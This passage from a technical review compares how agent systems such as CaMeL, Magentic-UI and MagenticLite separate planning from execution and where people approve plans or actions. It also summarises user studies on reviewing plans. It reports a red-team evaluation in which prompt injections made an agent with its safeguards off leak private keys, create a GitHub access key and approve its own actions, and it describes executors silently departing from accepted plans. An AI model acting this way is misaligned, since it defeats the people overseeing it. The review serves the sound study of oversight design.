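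One reply is to write the alternatives into the plan. The buyer's program could order from Supplier A if Supplier B refuses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes questions into the program, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. During the run, another model answers each question, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

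The programs become long, averaging 213 lines and 40 branches, against 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the longer programs' steps never ran. One program per task, written in advance, succeeded on 31 (28%) of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved while watching the screen. When the planner wrote five programs per task, at least one succeeded on 62 (57%). The higher figure assumes that somebody can try all five and pick the one that worked, so, like the search executor's results, it doesn't apply to placing orders.

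Foerster and colleagues point out that a person can inspect such a program before it runs. In principle this is a strong checkpoint, because the program includes every action the system could take. But a plan that covers more contingencies is harder to approve. Few buyers could check 213 lines of Python with 40 branches, and the branch that matters may be hard to spot.

Branches don't help when the data contains the steps to follow, as Foerster and colleagues acknowledge. If the buyer asks the system to return some filters by following the procedure in the supplier's email, the planner can't write that procedure into the program without reading the email.

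The system can instead call the planner again during the run. Fides, another design with a separate planner, does this before every action but hides the tools' outputs from the planner. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on 60 tasks, their versions of Fides and CaMeL solved about the same number when each had five attempts. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

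If the planner may also read the results, as LLMCompiler's planner does, it can follow the returns procedure. But the new plan then depends on those results as well as on the buyer's request. The code should check the new plan as strictly as the original, and the buyer should probably see it before anything irreversible happens.

Asking for fresh approval every time would soon lead to approval fatigue. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests matching the approval to the risk. Reading public data would need only an automatic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any input came from an untrusted source. Sending an email or a payment would always need stronger approval. The proposal comes from a security company and includes no test of how many tasks CaMeL would complete under it.

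Asking the buyer to approve the order just before it goes to Supplier A fits CaMeL well, because the interpreter already has the information she needs. The interpreter could show her the full email and the recipient's address, with a note that the address came from her inbox. She would then be approving the actual email, whereas in the original program the recipient was still a variable.

### Order, authority, disclosure and checkpoint

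| Test | AnalysisAgent | CaMeL | Robot Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: is the decision complete before the action? | The stages are fixed, but the agent chooses its actions within them as it goes | Every possible call is in the program, though data can select a branch and fill in inputs | The list of actions is, though some values arrive during the run |
| Authority: can the executor go beyond the plan? | Not in the first stage; later, it can do most of what a terminal allows | No, but an input can be wrong | No, unless the checks leave something out |
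| Disclosure: does a change of course produce a revised plan? | No; there are only summaries of each stage | The program stays the same during a run, and a denied call comes with a reason | The planner may revise an invalid plan once before the run; a failed action ends the mission with a report |
| Checkpoint: does the run wait for a person? | No | Not by default, but a policy could ask the user before a call | No |

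In CaMeL and the Robot Orchestrator, the executor can't silently re-plan, because it can't make a call that the plan doesn't contain. A person's approval of the plan therefore limits the executor's actions more than it does in Plan-and-Act or SWE-agent, where the model can depart from the plan right after approval.

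## Plan approval and action approval in Magentic-UI

CaMeL's plans are programs, so a person who approves one has to read code. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) considered Python plans for their agent but chose ordinary sentences, giving up some flexibility so that users could read and edit the plan. Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and works with files. It waits for a person's approval before starting a plan, and again before an action that looks irreversible or harmful. The two approvals cover different things, so an action can pass one and fail the other.

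### One order from request to final answer

A lead agent called the Orchestrator writes the plan and assigns its steps to a WebSurfer, which operates a browser; a Coder, which writes and runs code; and a FileSurfer, which reads and converts files. It can also assign a step to the user, who counts as another member of the team.

Suppose a buyer asks for 20 water filters from the cheaper of her two suppliers. The Orchestrator first judges whether the request is clear, and might ask which size of filter she needs. It then shows her a plan in which each step has an agent, a title and details. An invented plan in this format could be:

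```
Step 1  WebSurfer   Compare prices
        Find the unit price on the websites of
        Supplier A and Supplier B.

Step 2  WebSurfer   Place the order
        Order 20 filters from the cheaper supplier.
```

The Orchestrator can search the web while it writes the plan, so the plan may contain facts that ReWOO's Planner would have left blank. The buyer can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or type a comment. If she knows Supplier B charges for delivery, she can add delivery to the comparison. After each change, the Orchestrator writes an updated plan for her to review. No step runs until she accepts a plan by pressing or typing "Accept".

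The Orchestrator then works through the plan one step at a time. It sends an instruction to an agent, reads the reply and decides whether the step is complete. The buyer can pause the run, watch the browser or take it over. At the end she gets an answer and a record of the actions, grouped by step. She can ask follow-up questions, and a question that requires new actions starts a new planning phase. Like the check by ReWOO's Solver, her review of the record comes too late to stop a wrong order.

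### When the plan fails

Magentic-UI's way of handling a refused order comes from an earlier system that worked without a person, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe. Magentic-One's Orchestrator runs two loops. In the outer loop it keeps a task ledger containing known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a plan. In the inner loop it answers five questions before each instruction and records the answers in a progress ledger:

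- Has the team completed the task?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or makes no progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop, analyzes what went wrong, revises the ledger and the plan, and has every agent clear its context. Nobody approves the new plan, and approval would do little to constrain the agents, because Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint that neither the Orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow exactly.

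Magentic-UI keeps the progress ledger but ties it to the current step of the accepted plan. In each round, the Orchestrator records whether the step is complete, whether the plan needs changing, and which agent to instruct and what to ask it to do. If the plan needs changing, the Orchestrator returns to planning mode and writes a new one, which the user must approve before execution resumes. The paper's text, its algorithm, and Microsoft Research's launch announcement, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, all describe this requirement. In one published test, when a login page requested far-reaching account permissions, the system wrote a new plan and paused until the user approved it.

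If WebSurfer reports that Supplier B refused the order, the buyer sees a revised plan to order from Supplier A, and the run waits for her response. This is open re-planning with a human checkpoint. LLMCompiler's loop could have included such a checkpoint but didn't.

Such requests could be frequent on hard tasks. On WebGames, a set of 53 browser puzzles, the system re-planned in 52.9% of tasks. That figure is probably high because each puzzle displays a password when solved, and the agent keeps trying until it finds one. Most tasks don't signal failure so clearly.

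Developers can also switch off plan approval in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents that includes Magentic-One's Orchestrator. Plan review is on by default in .NET and off by default in Python. When it is on, a plan revised after a stall goes back to the person with the current progress and a flag that a stall caused the revision. Two applications with the same Orchestrator can therefore differ in whether anyone approves the plan, and their users might not know.

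### Who starts a revision in Cocoa

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a scientific researcher and an agent plan together in a shared document, and either can carry out a step. Mozannar and colleagues compare it with their own system and report that Cocoa can't re-plan dynamically outside the planning phase, and that its agent can't hand a step to the user during the run.

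Feng and colleagues describe planning and execution in Cocoa as interleaved, which seems inconsistent with a single planning phase at the start. Both descriptions could be accurate if the person can return to the plan between steps but the system doesn't revise it by itself. In that case, the buyer would have to notice the refused order and edit the plan, whereas Magentic-UI's Orchestrator would propose the edit. Cocoa's plan would never change without her, but she would get less help noticing when it needs to change.

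### Changes inside a step

In Magentic-UI, the buyer sees a revised plan only if the Orchestrator writes one. WebSurfer can take several actions for each instruction, and Mozannar and colleagues report that after an error, agents can re-plan within a step without returning to the Orchestrator. The researchers also found that agents often did more than the step described. WebSurfer could respond to the refusal by changing 20 to 25 and resubmitting the form, while the 20 in step 2 of the plan would stay unchanged.

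In Magentic-One, WebSurfer turned each request into a single browser action and then reported back. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, because the Orchestrator decides what to do but can't act on the page itself. Magentic-UI added human approval of the plan but also gave the executor more freedom between approvals.

Short plans add to this freedom. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks, so one step may cover half a task. Longer plans would settle more in advance, but Mozannar and colleagues warn that reviewing them could take too much effort from the user. Five of the 12 people in their user study already found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step.

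### The action guard

Before an agent acts, the proposed action passes through an action guard. The developer labels each kind of action in advance.

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve or reject it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model judges whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling | The action runs at once |

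The middle group needs a judge because a click may open a menu or spend money. The judge receives the proposed action and the history of the run, and returns yes or no. Its prompt tells it to consider whether the action could affect safety, privacy or other people, or would be hard to undo. Purchases, emails and submitted forms require approval, while ordinary search queries don't. When unsure, the judge should require approval. The user can also set the guard to require approval for every action. Separately, the agent must ask the user before it visits any site that isn't on a list of allowed websites.

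These criteria concern the effects of an action. The prompt hardly mentions the plan, apart from one example about code that creates files "that were not approved", and it includes no check on whether the current step calls for the action. The developer's labels can't provide that check either, because they are set before any plan exists. The guard therefore separates actions that are easy to undo from those that are not, wherever they fall in the plan. The boundary between planner and executor is at the point where the user accepts the plan.

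The table shows how both approvals apply to the order of water filters, assuming that Supplier B is cheaper, the judge follows its prompt and the buyer has allowed all the websites involved.

| WebSurfer's action | Within the accepted plan? | Does the guard ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the price on Supplier B's website | Yes | No |
| Take Supplier B's price from a reseller's page | No | No |
| Order 20 filters from Supplier B | Yes | Yes |
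| Order 25 filters from Supplier B | No | Yes |

Reading the reseller's price passes the guard but doesn't match the plan. Reading a page is harmless in itself, but the price found there could decide the purchase. If the reseller charges €4.50, WebSurfer will conclude that Supplier A is cheaper. A participant in the user study ran into a similar error when the agent chose prices for a Monday after being told to use a weekend day.

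Conversely, the order for 20 filters follows the accepted plan exactly, but the buyer may still reject it if the form adds a €15 delivery charge that nobody knew about when she accepted the plan.

With the order for 25 filters, the guard gives the buyer a chance to stop a change made to the plan without her knowledge, but only because the action is a purchase. It would have required her approval for 20 filters too, so she has to notice the quantity herself. She can then only approve or reject the action. Four participants also wanted to be able to change the plan at this point.

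The guard can't catch an omission. If WebSurfer never visits Supplier A's website, there is no action for the guard to examine.

### Asking the user for help last

The Orchestrator decides when to involve the user partly based on a short description of her, like the one it has for each agent. According to this description, the Orchestrator may ask her questions to clarify the task, but should do its best with the other agents before asking her for help. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt people as little as possible. They chose this wording through informal trials and note that they had no objective measure of the right moment to interrupt.

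For a CAPTCHA, this rule does little harm beyond a delay. After a refused order, however, the agents could try a larger order or a different product before telling the buyer that anything has gone wrong. If they do so within one step, the guard is the only checkpoint left before an unwanted purchase. Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One suggested that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about her budget and whether she is vegan.

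### What the evaluations tested

Mozannar and colleagues switched off plan approval, help from the user and the action guard to compare Magentic-UI with autonomous agents. The resulting scores, such as 82.2% on WebVoyager, therefore provide no evidence about these checkpoints.

In another experiment, a language model simulated the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. This simulated user commented on plans, helped when asked, and supplied an answer if Magentic-UI didn't produce one. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o.

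| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| o4-mini, a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving the task | 51.9% | 10% |

These gains are large for so few requests, but much of the improvement may come from what the simulated user knew. The user with the written plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, compared with a total gain of 35 tasks. The written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers tuned this user not to reveal it, and found that the user revealed it in only 6% of the tasks that Magentic-UI answered itself. That check doesn't cover the tasks in which the simulated user gave the answer.

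Mozannar and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But a real person may not have a written solution, and may accept a plan without reading it closely. The experiment also measured how much a helpful user improves answers, not whether a user rejects a bad plan or stops a harmful action.

The 12 people in the user study each spent an hour with Magentic-UI and supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing prices for an aquarium. They rated its usability at 74.58 out of 100, though only five agreed that they would use it frequently. Seven often edited plans to add their own preferences. Four found that it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't applied their changes.

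Six participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to request a change of plan and then approve the new plan. These complaints, made within the first hour, fit Mitchell and colleagues' warning about approval fatigue. Three participants felt more comfortable leaving agents to run in the background because of the safeguards. That is reasonable, but fewer people will then be watching for departures that the safeguards miss.

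Apart from the survey answers about usability and frequent use, these counts come from open-ended comments, so other participants may have agreed without saying so. The researchers also didn't plant any faulty plans or harmful actions. The study is useful for learning how people experience the checkpoints, but it is weak evidence of how often the checkpoints prevent mistakes. A later experiment with 248 people addressed the separate question of how well people judge plans.

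Only the safety evaluation tested whether the checkpoints stop a run when they should. It consisted of 24 scenarios, including fake browser updates, requests for private files and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or file). None of the attacks succeeded against the default configuration. Grouping the published outcomes by what happened gives these counts:

| Outcome | Scenarios |
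|---|---|
| The system wrote a new plan and waited for approval | 15 |
| The agent ignored or avoided the attack and carried on | 4 |
| The agent asked for permission before acting | 3 |
| A website block or the isolated environment prevented harm | 2 |

Approval of new plans accounts for most of this result. But each pause depended on the model detecting that something was wrong, and a hidden instruction that blended in with the task might not have prompted a new plan. The evaluation also counts a pause as a success, even though a tired user might have given approval. In the three cases where the agent asked for permission, it would have tried to read a private file if the user had approved, but it would have failed because the file wasn't in its isolated environment.

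The researchers repeated the tests with the safeguards disabled, using GPT-4o. By varying the wording of a prompt injection, they got the agent to leak private keys and create a lasting access key for GitHub. They also got it to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. Human approval therefore depends on keeping the agent away from the "Accept" button, which the default configuration does by blocking the interface's address. Because the researchers disabled the safeguards together, the comparison can't show how much plan approval or the action guard contributed.

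### MagenticLite and the move towards approving actions

Microsoft released a successor, MagenticLite, on 21 May 2026, according to the Japanese trade report *「賢さよりツール連携力が重要」 Microsoftが実験的な小型AIエージェント基盤を公開* (@IT, 2026). Microsoft Research's announcement, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, describes a system built for small models, in which MagenticBrain plans, writes code and delegates, and Fara1.5 operates the browser.

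MagenticLite plans step by step. As in Magentic-UI, users can see the agent's reasoning and actions, take control, and give explicit approval at "critical points" such as payments and logins. The list of features kept from Magentic-UI does not include an editable plan that the user accepts before the run. The code repository's introduction, Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, also describes a check before critical actions, and the repository keeps the older Magentic-UI on a separate branch.

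Approval seems to have moved from the plan to the action, which makes sense for a system that starts without a complete plan. The buyer could stop the payment but might have no say beforehand in which suppliers the system compares.

MagenticLite also identifies critical actions differently. Magentic-UI uses the developer's labels and a separate call to a judge, while MagenticLite relies at least partly on Fara1.5, the same model that clicks the buttons. If Fara1.5 misreads a page, it could choose the wrong action and also fail to flag it. Ghanem describes a similar overlap between the errors of a builder and a verifier.

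Microsoft Research also adjusted the critical points so that they no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. This should reduce the unnecessary interruptions that participants complained about in Magentic-UI. The announcement includes benchmark scores but no figures for how often the new version misses a critical action or pauses needlessly.

### Where the two approvals leave the boundary

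| Test | Magentic-One | Magentic-UI |
|---|---|---|
| Order: is the decision complete before the action? | The plan comes first, but only as a hint | The user accepts all the steps first, and agents settle the details during each one |
| Authority: can the executor go beyond the plan? | Yes | Yes, within a step, subject to the guard and the list of allowed websites |
| Disclosure: does a change of course produce a revised plan? | Yes, after repeated stalls | Yes, if the Orchestrator makes the change; an agent's own change appears only in the record of its actions |
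| Checkpoint: does the run wait for a person? | No | Yes, before each new plan and before actions that the guard flags |

A developer could link the two approvals more closely by prompting the judge to also check whether the current step calls for the action. The judge could then flag the order for 25 filters as a departure from the plan, so the buyer would no longer have to spot the quantity herself. It might also flag a click on the reseller's page. Actions labeled "never irreversible" would still bypass the judge. To check those against the plan, the developer would have to send them to the judge too, which would slow the run.

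## What 248 people did with an agent's plan and its execution

Magentic-UI waits for a person to accept each plan, but its evaluations never tested whether real users would notice a faulty one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 participants, who worked through six everyday tasks with an agent. Three of the six plans the agent wrote were flawed. The agent used LangChain's plan-and-execute code and GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. All its tools were simulated, so it moved no real money and booked no real flights.

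### Six tasks and four levels of involvement

The tasks were to exchange currency, pay off a credit card, book a TV repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. People in a pilot study rated the first three as riskier. Those three also had the flawed plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

The 248 participants were in four groups: 63 people could not intervene in the plan or its execution, 64 could intervene only in the execution, 61 only in the plan, and 60 in both.

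People who could change the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and open a list of the agent's tools. People who could intervene during execution saw each action before it ran. They could accept it, send a comment and get a new proposal, or choose a tool and fill in its inputs themselves. After it ran, they could have the step repeated. Nobody could change the plan once execution had begun.

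For the group that could both edit plans and intervene during execution, the software separates deciding from acting more strictly than Magentic-UI does by default, because the plan is final before the first action and every action waits for approval. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene during execution, 114 changed at least one action.

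### Two trades in one step

In the currency task, the user asks the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Shortened, the agent's plan was:

```
1    Log in to the account
2    Conduct foreign exchange transactions
     2.1  Buy 10,000 euros
     2.2  Sell 5,000 US dollars
```

The plan includes both trades with the right amounts. But this executor turns each main step into exactly one tool call. It logs in for step 1, buys the euros for step 2, and stops without selling the dollars. To fix this, a participant had to split step 2 so that the sale became step 3.

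None of the 127 people with a fixed plan completed both trades. Those who approved each action could have noticed that the sale was missing, but they could not add a step for it. Of the 121 people who could edit the plan, about 14 succeeded.

Someone reading the plan as ordinary English would have little reason to object. The flaw lies in how this executor handles a step, which was explained in the tutorial but isn't in the plan. LangChain's original executor, which runs a ReAct loop on each step, might have made both trades from the same plan. So a reviewer has to understand both the plan and how the executor will carry it out.

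### Where involvement helped and where it did harm

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole task in enough detail. The table shows the ratings before and after editing, given as a range where the two editing groups differed, and the percentage of runs with a correct result.

| Task | Plan rating, before → after | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
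|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The average success rates don't differ significantly, but the rates on some individual tasks do. Success rose on the currency task, where editing improved the plan, and fell on the alarm task, where editing made it worse. Editing may have done somewhat more damage than the table shows, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

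Deleting too much may explain some of the harm. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some found the plans too detailed, but the executor took its inputs from those details, so cutting what looked unnecessary could remove something it needed.

Intervening during execution clearly helped only with the trip. The plan was good and called for asking the user to choose an itinerary, but the agent tended to propose the first one, which didn't match the request. Participants who reviewed actions had a checkpoint at that step. Their success rate was almost four times as high as with no involvement, but more than three-quarters of them still ended with a wrong result.

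Reviewing only the plan could not have prevented these errors. Across all tasks, 235 of the 717 runs that started from a top-rated plan failed, nearly always because the executor chose a wrong input or couldn't produce a valid action. The failure rate depends heavily on the trip task, which accounted for at least 108 of these failures.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* cites the experiment in recommending automatic planning with user-involved execution for many critical systems. The averages offer little support for that, since this combination succeeded in 53% of runs, against 54% with no user involvement. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that planning with the agent could let users watch execution less closely, but the group that edited plans and then left execution to the agent had the lowest average success rate, at 47%.

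### Effort and confidence

Involvement also made the work harder. On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, taking part in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while taking part in execution affected effort and how well people thought they had done. People who did both needed longer, and the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the planned 30. Their average gain was two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

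People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and people who supervised execution were less confident in the execution. Confidence was highest in the group that could do neither. He and colleagues present the loss of confidence as a drawback, but the agent failed in about half of all runs, so some of the loss was justified. It would have been useful if people had also become better at telling which runs would fail, but they did not.

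### Trust in good and bad plans

After seeing each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. With $q$ as the plan's rating, the study scores calibrated trust as

$$
CT_p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if trust = yes and } q = 5, \text{ or trust = no and } q < 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The average was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Half of the original plans were good, so a person who trusted all of them without reading them would also have scored 0.50. The next table gives the answers for the group with no involvement, calculated from the published scores.

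| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two trades in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | No step to find the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | A last step that matches no tool | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip | None | 81% | 6% |

The credit card and trip tasks show a weakness in the measure. Participants scored 0 for trusting the credit card plan, although most runs succeeded despite the flaw, and 1 for trusting the trip plan, although the run nearly always failed. Judging trust by results instead doesn't change the conclusion. On average, 87% of this group trusted the three plans that usually worked, and the same share trusted the three that usually failed.

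This matters for any checkpoint that relies on a person. Let $p$ be the share of plans that are flawed, $b$ the probability that a reviewer approves a flawed plan, and $g$ the probability that she approves a good one. The share of approved plans that are flawed is then

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)\,g}.$$

If $b = g$, this equals $p$, and approved plans are flawed as often as unreviewed plans. The two groups with fixed plans trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones. If people approved plans at those rates, the software would still have a boundary, because it would wait for approval of a complete plan before running it, but review would reject good and flawed plans at the same rate. If reviewers instead approved only 30% of the flawed plans, the share of flawed plans among those approved would fall from half to about a quarter.

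Saying you trust a plan is easier than approving it, and these participants couldn't reject anything. People with a real veto might read more carefully. But the participants who could edit plans had more control than a veto gives, and most of them still didn't fix the currency plan.

He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible. All six were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the default plans "looked fine". This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the researchers didn't vary how plausible a plan looked. In the currency task, people may instead have forgotten the rule of one action per step. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had gone right.

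### Low stakes and an old model

A participant who got the currency trade right earned a bonus of five pence. Someone about to exchange her own 10,000 euros would probably check more carefully. The plans were also short, with two to four main steps and more detailed steps below them. A longer plan would take more effort to review, so these results may be too optimistic about long plans.

A current model would write fewer flawed plans and make fewer invalid tool calls than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's agents. The findings about people are less likely to be out of date, and better agents could make reviewing harder. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), some people described checking less once an AI system had done well. A reviewer who has approved 50 good plans in a row may not read the next one closely.

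### Later studies of plans and finished work

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people trusted a conventional planning program more than a language model and judged the program's plans more accurately. This doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, because the program's plans were also more often correct, and someone who approves nearly everything will be right more often when most plans are good. Written explanations helped people judge the language model's plans while barely changing how much they trusted it. Refining the plans raised trust without clearly improving judgement.

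In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people tried a planning mode for a spreadsheet agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 10 changed the first plan and only two edited it directly, but 14 spoke well of being able to do so. Most preferred the planning mode, though their spreadsheets were much the same without it. The study had no planted errors, so leaving a plan alone may often have been the right choice, but a feature can still make people feel in control without affecting the result.

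People were more willing to answer the agent's questions. They directly answered 88 of 99, and 44% of the requirements they expressed came from those answers. A buyer of water filters may benefit more from being asked "Would you take 25 if the minimum is above 20?" than from being given a plan she has to search for problems.

Other evidence suggests that people catch some kinds of flaw more easily than others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals working without AI improved a flawed plan and reviewed a flawed data analysis. More than half found most of the errors stated in the text, but almost nobody found those that required checking a claim against its evidence. Expertise helped only a little in the study's main task, which people did with an agent. Four of six experts and seven of nine novices missed a basic error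 in their own prediction models. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* recommends expert approval of plans for the highest-risk uses. The sample was very small, but these results suggest that an expert's approval does not guarantee that a plan is sound.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues concerns finished code, but its results suggest the same conclusion. Its 36 participants readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, some developers treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. A plan that hasn't been run has no test results, so its reviewer has to find the errors without them.

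He and colleagues propose two ways to provide one. The agent could first simulate the execution, so that a person can see the result before deciding whether to change the plan. Or the planning screen could show the predicted action beside each step. In the currency task, step 2 would list a purchase of euros and no sale of dollars. Participants would still have to notice the missing sale, but they would no longer have to remember how the executor works.
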